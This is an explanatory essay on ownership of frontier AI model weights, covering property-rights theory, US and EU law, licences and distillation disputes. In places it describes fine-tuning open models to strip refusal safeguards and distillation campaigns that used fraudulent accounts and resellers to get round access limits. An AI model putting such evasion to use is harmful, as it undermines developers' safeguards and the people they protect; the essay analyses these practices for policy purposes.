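# Whether frontier AI model weights should be private property, a commons or held in trust

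## What model weights are and which rights over them can be assigned

Model weights are the numbers inside an artificial intelligence model that determine how it behaves. Developers store a language model such as GPT or Claude as a file containing a very long list of these numbers, together with instructions for multiplying and adding them in the right order. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run and change the model, so control over the model is largely control over the file.

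The weights of frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest general capability that exists at the time, are mostly controlled by the companies that trained them. Some companies keep the weights private and sell access to the model's outputs, while others publish them. A defined community could instead govern the weights under rules its members help to make, which is what political scientists mean by a commons. Trustees could hold them for named beneficiaries or a stated purpose. A regulator could leave them with the company and set the terms on which the company must serve the public, or a government could own the model outright. All of these arrangements allocate the same few rights over the weights.

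### From training to a running model

A developer starts with a network whose weights are random numbers. A program feeds the network a stretch of text, computes a prediction of the next word, and measures the error. The program then uses calculus to find which direction of change in each weight would have reduced the error, and moves every weight slightly in that direction. Each weight *w* becomes *w* − η·∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the error and η is a small number that sets the step size. After repeating this over trillions of words, the network can continue almost any text sensibly.

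A second stage of training makes this text-continuing model useful. In *Kimi K3* (2026), its technical report on the large model of that name, the Chinese company Moonshot AI highlights reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards successful attempts at a task and adjusts the weights to make similar attempts more likely. Nobody chooses the individual weights, and reading the file reveals little about what the model will do. Bateman, Baer and colleagues point out in *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (2024) that nobody can yet analyse a model as fully as ordinary software code, even with access to its weights.

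The file is also useless without the means to run it. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights at four bits each, of which 104 billion are used to produce any one token (a word or a fragment of one). The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, so it fits on a portable hard drive. But the chips running the model must keep the entire file in fast memory, because each new token may use a different fraction of the weights. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, puts the minimum at eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, which the model "can barely fit", or sixteen of the B200 type. Moonshot recommends 64 or more. The cloud company Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 older H100 chips at $64 an hour, or roughly $1,500 a day.

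The vLLM team also had to redesign part of its software's memory system before the program could serve K3 efficiently. A right to the file is therefore worth much less to someone without chips, and Bateman and colleagues warn that an open model with high running costs may do little to broaden access.

### Closed service, restricted sharing and open release

In July 2026, Moonshot took K3 through the main ways of sharing a model. At launch it offered K3 only as a service. Customers sent text to Moonshot's computers and paid $3 per million tokens of new input and $15 per million of output, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026). The developers of the leading GPT and Claude models normally keep the weights closed in this way, so they can refuse a request, cut off a customer, or change the model overnight.

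Restricted sharing came next. Five days before the public release, vLLM (2026) reported that selected partners, approved by both Moonshot and the vLLM team, were already testing deployments. Bateman and colleagues describe two more deliberate forms of restricted access. In staged release, the developer holds a model closely at first and then widens access in steps. In structured access, it gives particular outsiders a set level of access for a particular purpose.

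On 27 July Moonshot posted the file on a public website, making K3 an open-weight model, which anyone may download, run and modify. Willison found seven companies already offering it on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model services, most at Moonshot's price.

Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open weights from open source, a term he reserves for releases that also include the training data and code, so that others can replicate the model. Few developers release that much, and none of the sixteen notable open releases examined in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. Open models can still be strong. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long they took to match earlier scores of the proprietary leaders, and on 3 December 2026 put Kimi K3.1 Pro, a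 successor to K3, 93 days behind. Arguments about rights over frontier weights therefore apply, with a delay of a few months, to files already stored on thousands of disks.

Fine-tuning complicates any attempt to control a model. It is further training of a finished model, usually on a small set of examples, and it can add a skill or remove a safeguard at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that users of open-weight models can often remove the guardrails against hacking or weapons requests with little trouble.

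Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another, which passes on some of the ability without any copying of weights. It requires only the ability to query the model, so each answer from a closed model passes on a little of its value. Companies restrict distillation by contract. For example, the data company Databricks forbids customers of its Moonshot models to use outputs to train or distil a competing system. Hedlin proposes that the leading closed developers instead sell distillation rights to American open-weight developers.

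### Why weights are an unusual thing to own

Economists sort goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and by how hard it is to keep people out. *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* (Hess and Ostrom, 2003) gives an example of each combination. A doughnut is a private good, because eating it uses it up and the baker can easily refuse to hand it over. An irrigation system is a common-pool resource, because use depletes it and it is hard to fence. A country club can keep people out, but one member's visit takes little from another's. A sunset is a public good, because anyone can watch it without leaving less for others.

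Copying a weight file costs almost nothing and leaves the original intact, so the file never behaves like a doughnut, which only one person can eat. Levine, writing on knowledge as a commons, notes that Thomas Jefferson made the same point about ideas, which a listener receives "without lessening mine". Whether the file is more like a country club or a sunset depends on whether the developer has published it. The developer can keep people out with a password while the weights sit on its own servers, but it can't exclude anyone after publishing them.

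That change cannot be reversed. Hedlin writes that a developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, and that there is no "kill switch". Moonshot can refuse to release its next model, or attach harsher terms to it, but it cannot retrieve the copies of K3. A company or government that keeps a model closed can open it next year, but one that opens it also decides for whoever succeeds it. Opening a model may still be the right choice, since delay has drawbacks too, but wrongly opening one is harder to correct than wrongly keeping it closed.

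Using a weights file does not wear it out, so the usual worry about shared resources, that users will ruin them as herders overgraze an open pasture, mostly does not apply. The chips needed to run the model are scarce, however, because two people cannot use the same chip at full speed at the same time. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, adds that somebody has to host a model, document it and defend its licence, all of which takes limited money and effort. If a competitor gets a copy, the developer also loses the income from being the only seller, which helps to pay for training.

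### Five rights over one file

Ownership of such a thing does not have to be all or nothing. Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom, political scientists who studied how fishing communities govern their waters, broke property into five separate rights. In Schlager and Ostrom (1992), in *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources*, each right has a definition that carries over to weights with a little adjustment:

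- Access is the right to enter the resource, for instance to take a boat onto a fishing ground. For weights it is the right to query the model.
- Withdrawal is the right to take away its products, such as fish. The nearest equivalent is the right to copy the file.
- Management is the right to regulate use and improve the resource. Its holder may modify the weights and set the safeguards.
- Exclusion is the right to decide who gets access, and so to shut others out.
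- Alienation is the right to sell or lease the rights of management and exclusion, that is, to transfer control of the model.

The fit is loosest at withdrawal. A model's answers are products, as fish are, but someone who copies the weight file takes a working copy of the whole resource. In practice that person can then query the model without limit, alter it, remove its safeguards and pass it on, whatever the licence permits. A community can let people catch fish without giving up its other rights over the fishery, but granting the right to copy weights tends to give away the other rights too, and only law, contract or physical security can prevent this.

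Schlager and Ostrom also observed that people rarely have a right of access without a right of withdrawal, since there is little point in entering a fishing ground if you may not fish there. With closed models this is the most common position, because every paying chatbot customer may query the model but not copy its weights.

The main distinction among property rights is between using a resource and making the rules for its use. Access and withdrawal are rights of use, while the holders of management, exclusion and alienation rights decide what everyone else may do. In Alaska, for example, a salmon fisher may sell a permit, but the state decides how many permits exist. Similarly, a better price or a larger allowance of queries would not give the user of an AI service any say over its safeguards.

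Good stewardship does not seem to require the full set of rights either. Schlager and Ostrom report a study by Acheson and Wilson that compared lobster grounds on the coast of Maine that local crews defended against outsiders with neighbouring grounds that outsiders could enter. The defenders could not sell their rights, yet they caught 60 percent more lobsters per trap and earned more, about $22,900 a year against $16,400. The income figures come from only 27 people, and lobsters run out in a way that weights do not, so the numbers do not transfer to weights. The study probably still supports a more modest lesson, that a holder who can keep others out may have enough reason to look after a thing without being free to sell it.

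Those crews had no formal title to their grounds either. The law gave access to anyone with a licence, but the crews held their rights in practice by cutting the ropes of intruders' traps. Conversely, a developer whose weights are stolen may keep every legal right to exclude others but lose the ability to do so. Any arrangement therefore needs to be checked for both what the law grants, which is still partly unsettled for weights, and what the holder can enforce.

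Moonshot AI's licence for K3 gives away almost all rights over the model but lets the company exclude its larger competitors in hosting. Anyone may copy, modify, fine-tune and sell the software, including the weights. But a firm that sells access to hosted models, and whose group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Products with over 100 million monthly users, or over $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. Neither condition applies to purely internal use.

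### How six arrangements divide the rights

In their typical forms, the main arrangements distribute the five rights as follows.

| Arrangement | Query (access) | Copy (withdrawal) | Modify and set safeguards (management) | Shut others out (exclusion) | Transfer (alienation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private property, closed weights | Customers, on the company's terms | The company and hosts it approves | The company | The company | The company |
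| Open access | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone | Each holder, for their own copy | Nobody | Nobody has exclusive control to sell |
| Governed commons | Members, and outsiders they admit | Members, under common rules | Members collectively | Members collectively | Usually nobody |
| Trust | Beneficiaries, and others the trustees admit | Trustees and their custodians | Trustees, bound by the trust's purpose | Trustees | Trustees, if the trust's terms allow it |
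| Utility regulation | Every eligible customer, on regulated terms | The company | The company, within the regulator's rules | The company, but only on approved grounds | The company, often with the regulator's consent |
| Public ownership | Whomever the law admits | The public body and its contractors | The public body | The public body | The legislature, or the body under its rules |

Open access and a governed commons have separate rows in the table because people often confuse them. Hess and Ostrom distinguish them by whether a defined group has the legal right to exclude others, as in a commons, or no one does, as under open access. Writers on AI often call open-weight models a commons, but a file that anyone may download, with no membership and no collective say over its use, is much closer to open access. K3 is almost entirely open access, apart from the few rights that Moonshot reserved.

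Several arrangements differ in only a few rights. Utility regulation leaves the weights with the company, as private property does, and mainly takes away its freedom to choose its customers and prices. Trustees and a public agency might hold identical powers and differ only in whom they answer to. Hess and Ostrom describe even the modern corporation as a common-property regime, with rules for sharing control among its members, so a private company is less of a single owner than it seems.

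Private property, commons and trust therefore each cover a range of arrangements, and one model can fall under more than one of them. A company could keep the title to its weights and the income from serving them, let trustees decide whether to release them, and accept a regulator's rule that it must serve all customers on equal terms. Arguments over whether weights "should be a commons" often stall because one side means the right to query the model and the other means the right to copy the weights.

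Someone deciding about a particular model has to settle, roughly in this order:

1. Which of the five rights does the developer already hold under current law, and how firmly?
2. Who else has a claim, including the people whose writing went into the training data, and does it amount to a share of control or only of the proceeds?
3. Would releasing the weights do more good than harm, given that nobody can undo a release?
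4. If a community is to govern the weights, who belongs to it, and how will it enforce its rules?
5. If trustees are to hold the weights or some of the powers over them, what binds the trustees to their purpose?
6. If the company keeps the file, should a regulator set the terms of access, and should those terms extend to the chips?
7. Should a public body own the model, and could it afford to run and secure it?
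8. Under which arrangement does the holder have the strongest reason to spend money and time on preventing harm?
9. Which combination suits this model, with its particular capabilities, owner and users?

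## Establishing what the developer owns under current law

No American statute creates a property right in model weights. The US chapter of Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026*, a practitioners' guide, was written by Sidley Austin lawyers and matches each part of an AI system to an older kind of protection. Copyright can cover the code, patents some of the methods, and trade mark law the product's name. For the weights, the chapter points mainly to trade secret law and contract. A developer can therefore stop someone from using its model only if that person has broken a specific rule. This is usually possible when a thief takes a secret file, but often not when a stranger copies a published one.

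### Copyright

Copyright would suit a developer best because its owner can sue anyone who copies without permission, even someone who never agreed to a contract, and can attach conditions to each license. Weights probably don't qualify, for two reasons.

Copyright requires a human author, which model weights may lack. The US Copyright Office registers a work only if a human exercised "creative control" over it and "actually formed" its expressive elements. In 2023 the Office applied this rule to AI-generated text and images, comparing a user's prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, who decides how to carry them out. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue that the same reasoning covers weights, because engineers choose the data, the architecture and the training method but not the individual numbers.

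The other reason is that copyright does not cover purely functional things. Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation", whatever form it takes, and weights are a procedure for turning an input into an output. European law seems to lead to the same result. *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, a post on the blog of the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, applies an EU Court of Justice ruling that an element is not original if its technical function dictates its form, and a weight can only be expressed as the number it is.

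Developers' best argument for copyright in weights is the comparison with ordinary software. A compiled program is also a long string of numbers that people can't read, and in *Apple v. Franklin* (1983) a US appeals court held that copying one infringes copyright. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates text that a programmer wrote, so the compiled program derives from a human author's expression, while a weight file has no human-written original. The distinction seems sound, though it leaves open how much control over training makes someone an author. The Wolters Kluwer post allows that high-level control might be enough. According to Chambers, no US decision had squarely established copyright in weights by mid-2026.

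A developer could also claim the weights as a compilation of its training data, since US law gives thin protection to an original selection or arrangement of facts. But most training sets begin with automated collection of whatever is on the web, which involves little selection. By calling its weights a stored version of the data, the developer would also concede what authors suing AI companies allege, that the models contain copies of their work.

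Copyright probably covers the software that runs a model, but this does little to protect the weights, because anyone who copies them can run them with someone else's software.

### Patents and the European database right

A patent also binds people who have no contract with its owner, but it covers inventions, and a bare list of numbers is not one. Chambers bases this on *Digitech v. Electronics for Imaging*, in which a US appeals court refused a patent on data alone. A developer may still patent a training method or a way of building models if it improves the technology itself. In *Recentive v. Fox*, the same court held that applying generic machine learning to a new field is not enough for a patent. The US patent office has since become more open to AI claims, and in *Ex parte Desjardins* (2025) it told examiners not to reject them as a class.

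Even a strong patent of this kind covers the training method, not the weights, so a rival who obtains the weights may never need to repeat the patented step. The applicant must also describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, which reveals some of what the company would otherwise keep secret. Developers commonly patent a few improvements and keep the rest confidential.

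The European Union's Directive 96/9 gives database makers a right that the United States lacks. Anyone who invests substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting a database's contents can, for 15 years, stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of them. Because the right requires neither an author nor creativity, it is a natural candidate for protecting model weights, which computers produce at great expense.

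The weights would first have to count as a database, meaning a methodically arranged collection of independent items that a user can look up one by one. Anyone can look up a single weight, but the number means nothing on its own. In *OPAP*, the Court of Justice asked whether items keep their value when separated, and weights probably do not. The court later took a broader view in *Verlag Esterbauer*, accepting a topographical map as a database because the items on it had value for others who might want to extract them. The Wolters Kluwer post concludes from this that weights can qualify.

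The investment test is harder to pass. In *BHB v. William Hill*, a dispute over horse-racing data, the Court held that money spent finding and collecting existing material counts, but money spent creating the material does not. Training looks like creation, but the post suggests that weights represent information that already existed in the training data, or even that the numbers already existed and training merely organises them. The second suggestion goes too far, since it would mean that nobody could ever create a figure in a database. The first is better, but it again has the developer saying that its model stores other people's work.

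If model weights qualified for the EU database right, the publisher of an open-weight model could enforce its licence against people who never agreed to it. The right might cover fine-tuned descendants of a model as well as copies, and a substantial retraining could start a new 15-year term. But only makers based in the EU can hold the right, so the French company Mistral could try to claim it, while OpenAI and Moonshot could not.

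### Trade secrets

Closed weights fit trade secret law much better. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret if it meets two conditions:

- It has independent economic value because others do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out.
- Its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

Trade secret protection requires no registration and has no fixed term. Closed frontier weights easily meet the value condition, since a rival who had them could sell the same service without paying for the training. Tishler (2026), a litigator, finds in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* that such weights "comfortably satisfy" the criteria.

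Whether a company meets the secrecy condition depends on how it protects its secrets, and courts judge what is reasonable in context. Chambers describes a typical mix of confidentiality agreements, office rules, staff training, and technical controls such as encryption and limited access. A laboratory that let any employee copy its best model to a laptop might lose its legal claim to the model, so the law gives developers some reason to spend money on security.

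Trade secret protection is narrower than ordinary ownership because it applies only against people who acquire, use or disclose the secret wrongfully. A rival owes the developer nothing if it independently trains an equally good model, or if it lawfully buys a product and works out its secrets by studying it (reverse engineering).

Trade secret protection also ends when the secrecy does. WIPO's *Developing and protecting AI systems*, guidance from the United Nations agency for intellectual property, explains that information generally loses trade secret status if its owner discloses it without a confidentiality agreement. When Moonshot posted the K3 weights in July 2026, it permanently gave up trade secret protection for them, though it could keep that protection for its unpublished data and methods. A developer that publishes its weights keeps very few property rights in them.

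The law therefore protects the secrecy of weights more firmly than it protects ownership of them. A rule requiring the developer to publish its weights would end most of its legal protection, while a rule requiring it to serve every customer on equal terms would restrict its business but leave the secret and its related legal claims intact.

### Licences that may have nothing to license

Nearly every large developer also relies on contracts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers from using their services to build competing models. Publishers of open weights also attach licences, and Meta's licence for Llama 2 barred people from using the model to improve any other large language model. Many terms also ban harmful uses such as impersonation, fraud or weapons work.

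Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would enforce many of the terms developers place on the use of their models. An ordinary software licence relies on copyright. Copying the program without permission is illegal, so the owner can grant permission on conditions and withdraw it from anyone who breaks them. If weights carry no copyright, copying them needs no permission, and the developer may have nothing to grant or withdraw. Terms covering model outputs have the same weakness, because outputs usually have no human author and most developers assign any rights they might have in them to the user.

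That leaves the licence as a bare contract, which binds only people who agreed to it. US courts usually enforce terms that a user clicked to accept, and are much less willing to enforce terms that are only linked on the site. The big AI services mostly meet the standard for enforcement. But people often re-upload open models with the licence altered or missing, and whoever downloads such a copy has not agreed to the original terms.

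Federal law may override, or preempt, even a valid contract. Contract claims arise under state law, and the Copyright Act preempts state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Preemption can apply even to material that copyright does not protect, because Congress deliberately left facts and ideas free for everyone to use. If a website could forbid all copying of such material through its terms of use, it would effectively hold the right that Congress withheld.

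Courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract that restricts copying. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that a simple two-party contract is not equivalent to copyright because it binds only those parties, and many courts have followed it. The federal appeals court in New York ruled the other way in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a lyrics website that did not own the lyrics, accused Google of breaching its terms by copying its transcriptions, and the court rejected the claim as an attempt to control copying.

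In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), the social network X tried to use its terms to stop a company from harvesting public posts. Judge William Alsup in California asked more broadly whether enforcing the terms would obstruct the aims of copyright law. He refused to enforce them because X held only a non-exclusive licence to its users' posts, and because the terms would have overridden the public's right of fair use and restricted material that Congress meant to leave open.

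Under this reasoning, some AI terms are more vulnerable than others. Henderson and Lemley think a ban on training rival models is the least likely to survive, because it controls what people do with copied text that the developer does not own, almost exactly as Genius tried to do. Judges may also dislike it as a restraint on competition, especially when the company imposing it trained on other people's writing without permission. A ban on impersonating real people has a better chance because it targets a harm rather than copying. Terms about commercial use fall in between, because a promise to pay usually escapes preemption.

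Moonshot's requirement that large hosting firms sign a separate agreement for K3 is closest to a commercial term. A court that follows *ProCD* might well enforce it against a host that accepted the licence, but one that follows Alsup might see it as an attempt to control copies of something Moonshot does not own. Even if Moonshot won, it might not recover much money, because a developer that claims no property in the material will struggle to prove what it lost. As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued for damages or an injunction under such terms.

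### How much licences matter anyway

Henderson and Lemley present their argument as a prediction and concede that some terms could hold up where the user actually agreed to them, particularly in courts that follow *ProCD*. Alsup also distinguished X's mass terms of use from a contract that two sophisticated parties negotiate at arm's length. A signed hosting deal between Moonshot and a cloud company would therefore be much easier to enforce than the public licence that comes with the download. Nobody can say with confidence how a given court would treat the public licence until a developer sues.

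Licences also work as norms. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's advice to companies that want to use open models, calls the licence "the threshold issue" and advises companies to check it for limits on commercial use, redistribution and the training of competing models. The firm's clients would rather comply than fight a long case, even one they would probably win. Researchers take the terms seriously too. Henderson and Lemley mention a news report that a prominent researcher left Google because the company had trained on ChatGPT's output. Hosting firms have a further reason to comply with Moonshot's terms, since Moonshot gave approved partners early access to K3 and can choose different partners next time.

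Norms restrain people with reputations to lose, though, and the people the harmful-use terms are meant to stop often have none. Llama 3.2's policy also forbids removing Meta's safety measures, with no exception for good-faith research, so it might discourage a careful university from testing how easily the safeguards can be removed, though it would not deter a criminal. A board that publishes weights can reasonably expect its licence to influence large companies but to give almost no protection against anyone else.

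### A rival steals the file

Suppose a developer in California keeps its newest model closed and has published the weights of its previous one. The developer's legal claim is strongest if a rival breaks in and copies the closed model's weights. The developer could then sue for misappropriation of a trade secret and seek damages and an order against using the weights. The break-in would also violate computer-crime law.

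Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges for trade secret theft. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. The files were not model weights, but the same statute would cover weights that a developer had kept secret.

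Suing the company that benefits from a theft is harder. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he took secrets about its Grok model to bring to OpenAI, and then sued OpenAI separately. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI in February 2026 because xAI had shown only that eight of its employees left for OpenAI around the same time.

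xAI tried again with more detail about the hiring process. On 15 June Lin dismissed the new version and did not allow another. Asking a recruit about past projects is routine, she reasoned, and treating it as encouragement to steal would expose any employer that asked. The ruling does not weaken the claim against a person who takes files. It means that a developer needs evidence that the rival itself sought, received or used the secret, and a suspicious run of departures is not enough.

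The claim also loses practical value if the thief publishes the file. In 2023 Meta sent copyright takedown notices to sites hosting unofficial copies of its first Llama model, but gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the notices.

### A customer breaks the terms

If a customer of the closed service uses it to write fake political posts or run a scam, the developer can sue for breach of contract, with the uncertainty described above. It rarely needs to, because it can close the account. OpenAI did so in 2024 after a developer used its model to build a bot that imitated Dean Phillips, a candidate for the US presidency.

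Anti-hacking law adds little to the developer's protection. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person with lawful access to a computer system does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act merely by using that access for a forbidden purpose. Someone who gets a chatbot to answer a question it is meant to refuse has therefore probably not violated the Act. Henderson and Lemley expect claims against customers who get round a login or a ban to succeed more often.

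### A rival distils from the service

A rival may also distil the model through the service without copying the weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of doing this through over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

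The companies reached Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China, through resellers that spread the traffic over many accounts. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces training material for a model that is learning to reason. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic traced the accounts through network addresses, payment patterns and request data. It published a description of this evidence but not the data, so outsiders cannot easily check the attribution.

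Anthropic said the conduct violated its terms of service and regional restrictions. It listed four responses, none of them a lawsuit: better detection, sharing information with other companies and authorities, stricter identity checks, and changes that make outputs less useful for training. Anthropic also acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate method that laboratories routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models.

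Developers' weak legal position helps to explain the preference for technical defences. Copyright does not protect a model's outputs if nobody owns them, and Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether distillation is then theft or simply learning. The contract claim faces preemption, and a US judgment may be hard to collect from a company in Beijing or Shanghai. Trade secret law is the most interesting route, but as of May 2026 Tishler knew of no published decision applying it to distillation.

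The rival's best defence is that distillation is reverse engineering, which federal law expressly permits. It paid for a service open to the public, studied how the service behaved and built a competitor. The developer can reply that it sold only the model's answers, and that the rival reconstructed what the developer had chosen to withhold. Tishler finds support for the developer in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which a bot collected more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. Although each quote was public, the appeals court held that taking so many by machine could count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means.

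The analogy is imperfect because the bot copied part of Compulife's secret database of quotes, while a distilled model has different weights and resembles the original only in behaviour. False accounts may matter more than volume, because federal law treats misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a secret. A rival that lied about its identity and location therefore has a weaker defence than one that signed up under its own name.

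American companies also distill other companies' models. Testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Musk admitted that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and said it was standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own. As Tishler points out, validation and distillation both involve many structured queries and stored answers. A developer that sued would need to prove that the answers were used for training and not just testing.

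The US government has treated distillation mainly as a matter of national security. On 22 April 2026 a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), would require assessments of distillation campaigns, publicly list the entities responsible and authorise sanctions against them. The next day the White House science office issued a memorandum against "industrial-scale" distillation. It committed the government to share intelligence with AI companies and explore ways to hold perpetrators accountable, The Next Web reported. The memorandum also conceded that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (quoted in Asia Times).

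*White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the charge in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six companies, including Alibaba, and called distillation the core of those companies' development strategy. Their list of models that Moonshot had used includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to download.

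The agencies described the conduct as a breach of the American companies' terms of use, the same ground Anthropic had chosen. They advised developers to detect unusual traffic, share information, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Developers can alter answers without going to court, but a legitimate customer whom they wrongly suspect would receive worse answers without knowing it.

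Congress had not turned any of this into a new right by late 2026. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an October bill that would have the government write guidance for companies. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the Model Theft Act. Even that act, as Just Security outlines it, would impose sanctions on foreign companies. It would not make the developer the owner of what its model can do.

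Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, observes that the Justice Department argued on 1 September that training AI on copyrighted text is fair use, eight days before the agencies condemned Chinese companies for training on American outputs. These positions are compatible if the wrong was using fake accounts and breaking promises, but much harder to reconcile if it was learning from somebody else's text. A company that trained only on Claude answers that users had lawfully posted online would be doing roughly what the Justice Department defends.

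Distillation can also cause legal trouble for people who took no part in it. Tishler imagines a start-up that builds its product on an open model and later learns that the model's maker had distilled it unlawfully. Trade secret law applies to someone who "knew or had reason to know" of a misappropriation. If a court ever accepted that distillation can be misappropriation, the thousands of people who hold K3 might face questions about what they knew or had reason to know, and the September advisory would make it harder for them to claim ignorance.

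### A stranger modifies a released copy

In the last case, a stranger downloads the developer's older, published model, fine-tunes it until it no longer refuses dangerous requests, and uploads the result under a new name. The developer lost trade secret protection when it released the model, and copyright probably never covered the weights. A contract claim works only if the stranger accepted the licence, and someone who found a re-uploaded copy did not.

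Other statutes give the developer no more help. US law forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, but the Copyright Office concluded in 2024 that bypassing a model's safeguards does not break that law. Henderson and Lemley think a hacking claim would also fail, because the developer has already given the stranger access to the entire file. If the stranger had kept the developer's brand name, trade mark law might require them to rename the model, but they could still keep it.

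Some lawmakers nevertheless rely on licences. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to include a licence term obliging users to preserve the feature that marks outputs as AI-generated. If the licence is unenforceable, developers cannot use that term to make users comply. Henderson and Lemley recommend that legislatures prohibit harmful uses directly, as many already do for child sexual abuse images and defamation, because a public law binds anyone who holds a copy, even if they never saw the licence.

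## Weighing the claims of developers, data authors and the public

Current law protects secret model weights fairly well and published weights hardly at all, but legislators can change the law. Supporters and opponents of change both rely on moral arguments about who deserves control of a model. Most of these arguments are much older than computers, and some fit how models are trained better than others.

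### Labour and what it can earn

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) contains the best-known defence of property as something people earn rather than receive from a ruler. Locke begins with a world that God gave to everyone in common, and asks how one person can come to own an apple in it. Applied to a model, his answer runs:

1. Every person owns their own labour.
2. Someone who mixes labour with a thing held in common makes it their property, at least where there is "enough, and as good, left in common for others".
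3. Developers mixed their labour with text that was open to everyone, and left enough and as good behind.
4. So the developers own the weights.

Under Locke's theory of property, a company can claim the weights its staff and machines produce, even though no engineer chooses any individual weight. Locke lets people own what others produce for them, including the grass a man's horse has bitten and "the turfs my servant has cut".

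Developers were not the only people whose labour went into the models. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, cites an estimate by Kandpal and Raffel that the training text would be the largest cost of a major model if companies had to pay for its production. This holds even under assumptions that understate the cost of writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* by a factor of 400. Locke thought labour accounted for at least nine tenths of the value of what land yields. By that standard, the writers seem to have a larger stake than the engineers.

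The claim that writers own part of a model because their work went into it is open to an objection from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or just loses the juice. A person whose blog post was one of billions of pages in the training data is in much the same position. A developer can add that its engineers worked on the model while the writers worked on their own texts, and that each should own what they worked on.

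The proviso is easier to satisfy with text than with land. Locke argues that a man who drinks from a river injures nobody, because he leaves a whole river for the next person. A web page is still there in full after a company copies it, and rival developers train on the same public collections. Most people lack the chips and money to train a model on that text, but the proviso does not guarantee them those.

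A developer can't argue that copying a novel takes nothing from the novelist without weakening its own claim to the weights, because a developer whose weights are copied still has the file. A follower of Locke can condemn a rival for breaking in or lying to get the weights, but will struggle to condemn one that trains on model outputs that customers have posted openly. Labour gives a developer a good claim to use what it made and keep it secret, but a much weaker claim to be the only one who has it. To justify that exclusivity, the developer has to point to consequences.

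### Paying for the next model

Usually, nobody will pay to build models that others can copy for free. Let *F* be the cost of building a model, *c* the cost of serving one unit of output, *p* the price and *q* the quantity sold. Investors recover their money only if (*p* − *c*)*q* ≥ *F*. If every competitor can run the same file, competition pushes *p* down towards *c*, so (*p* − *c*)*q* shrinks towards zero and investors can't recover *F*.

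Moonshot is a partial counterexample, since it paid to train K3 and then published the weights. But it kept some exclusion through its hosting terms, and if the US agencies are right about its distillation, K3 also depends partly on investments that other companies funded through exclusion. Some exclusion is therefore probably necessary at the frontier, though K3 shows that it can be much less than a permanent monopoly on the weights.

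The incentive argument also justifies exclusion only for as long as the developer needs to recover *F*. Patents expire for this reason, but trade secrets can last forever. Open models are about three months behind the leaders, so a frontier model quickly loses its scarcity value. A rule that opened weights after a few years would therefore probably cost the developer little income, whatever its effect on misuse risk.

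Anyone who defends exclusive weights as an incentive for developers should worry about authors' incentives too. If a chatbot answers a question well enough that nobody visits the website it learned from, the website's income falls and its author has less reason to write the next page. The incentive argument also assumes that society wants more frontier models sooner, which people who fear those models deny.

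### Private owners as a check on the state

Milton Friedman defended private ownership in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) as a protection for dissent. He observed that in a market, paper suppliers sell to the communist *Daily Worker* as readily as to the *Wall Street Journal*. If the government owned the paper mills, its critics would have to ask it for paper.

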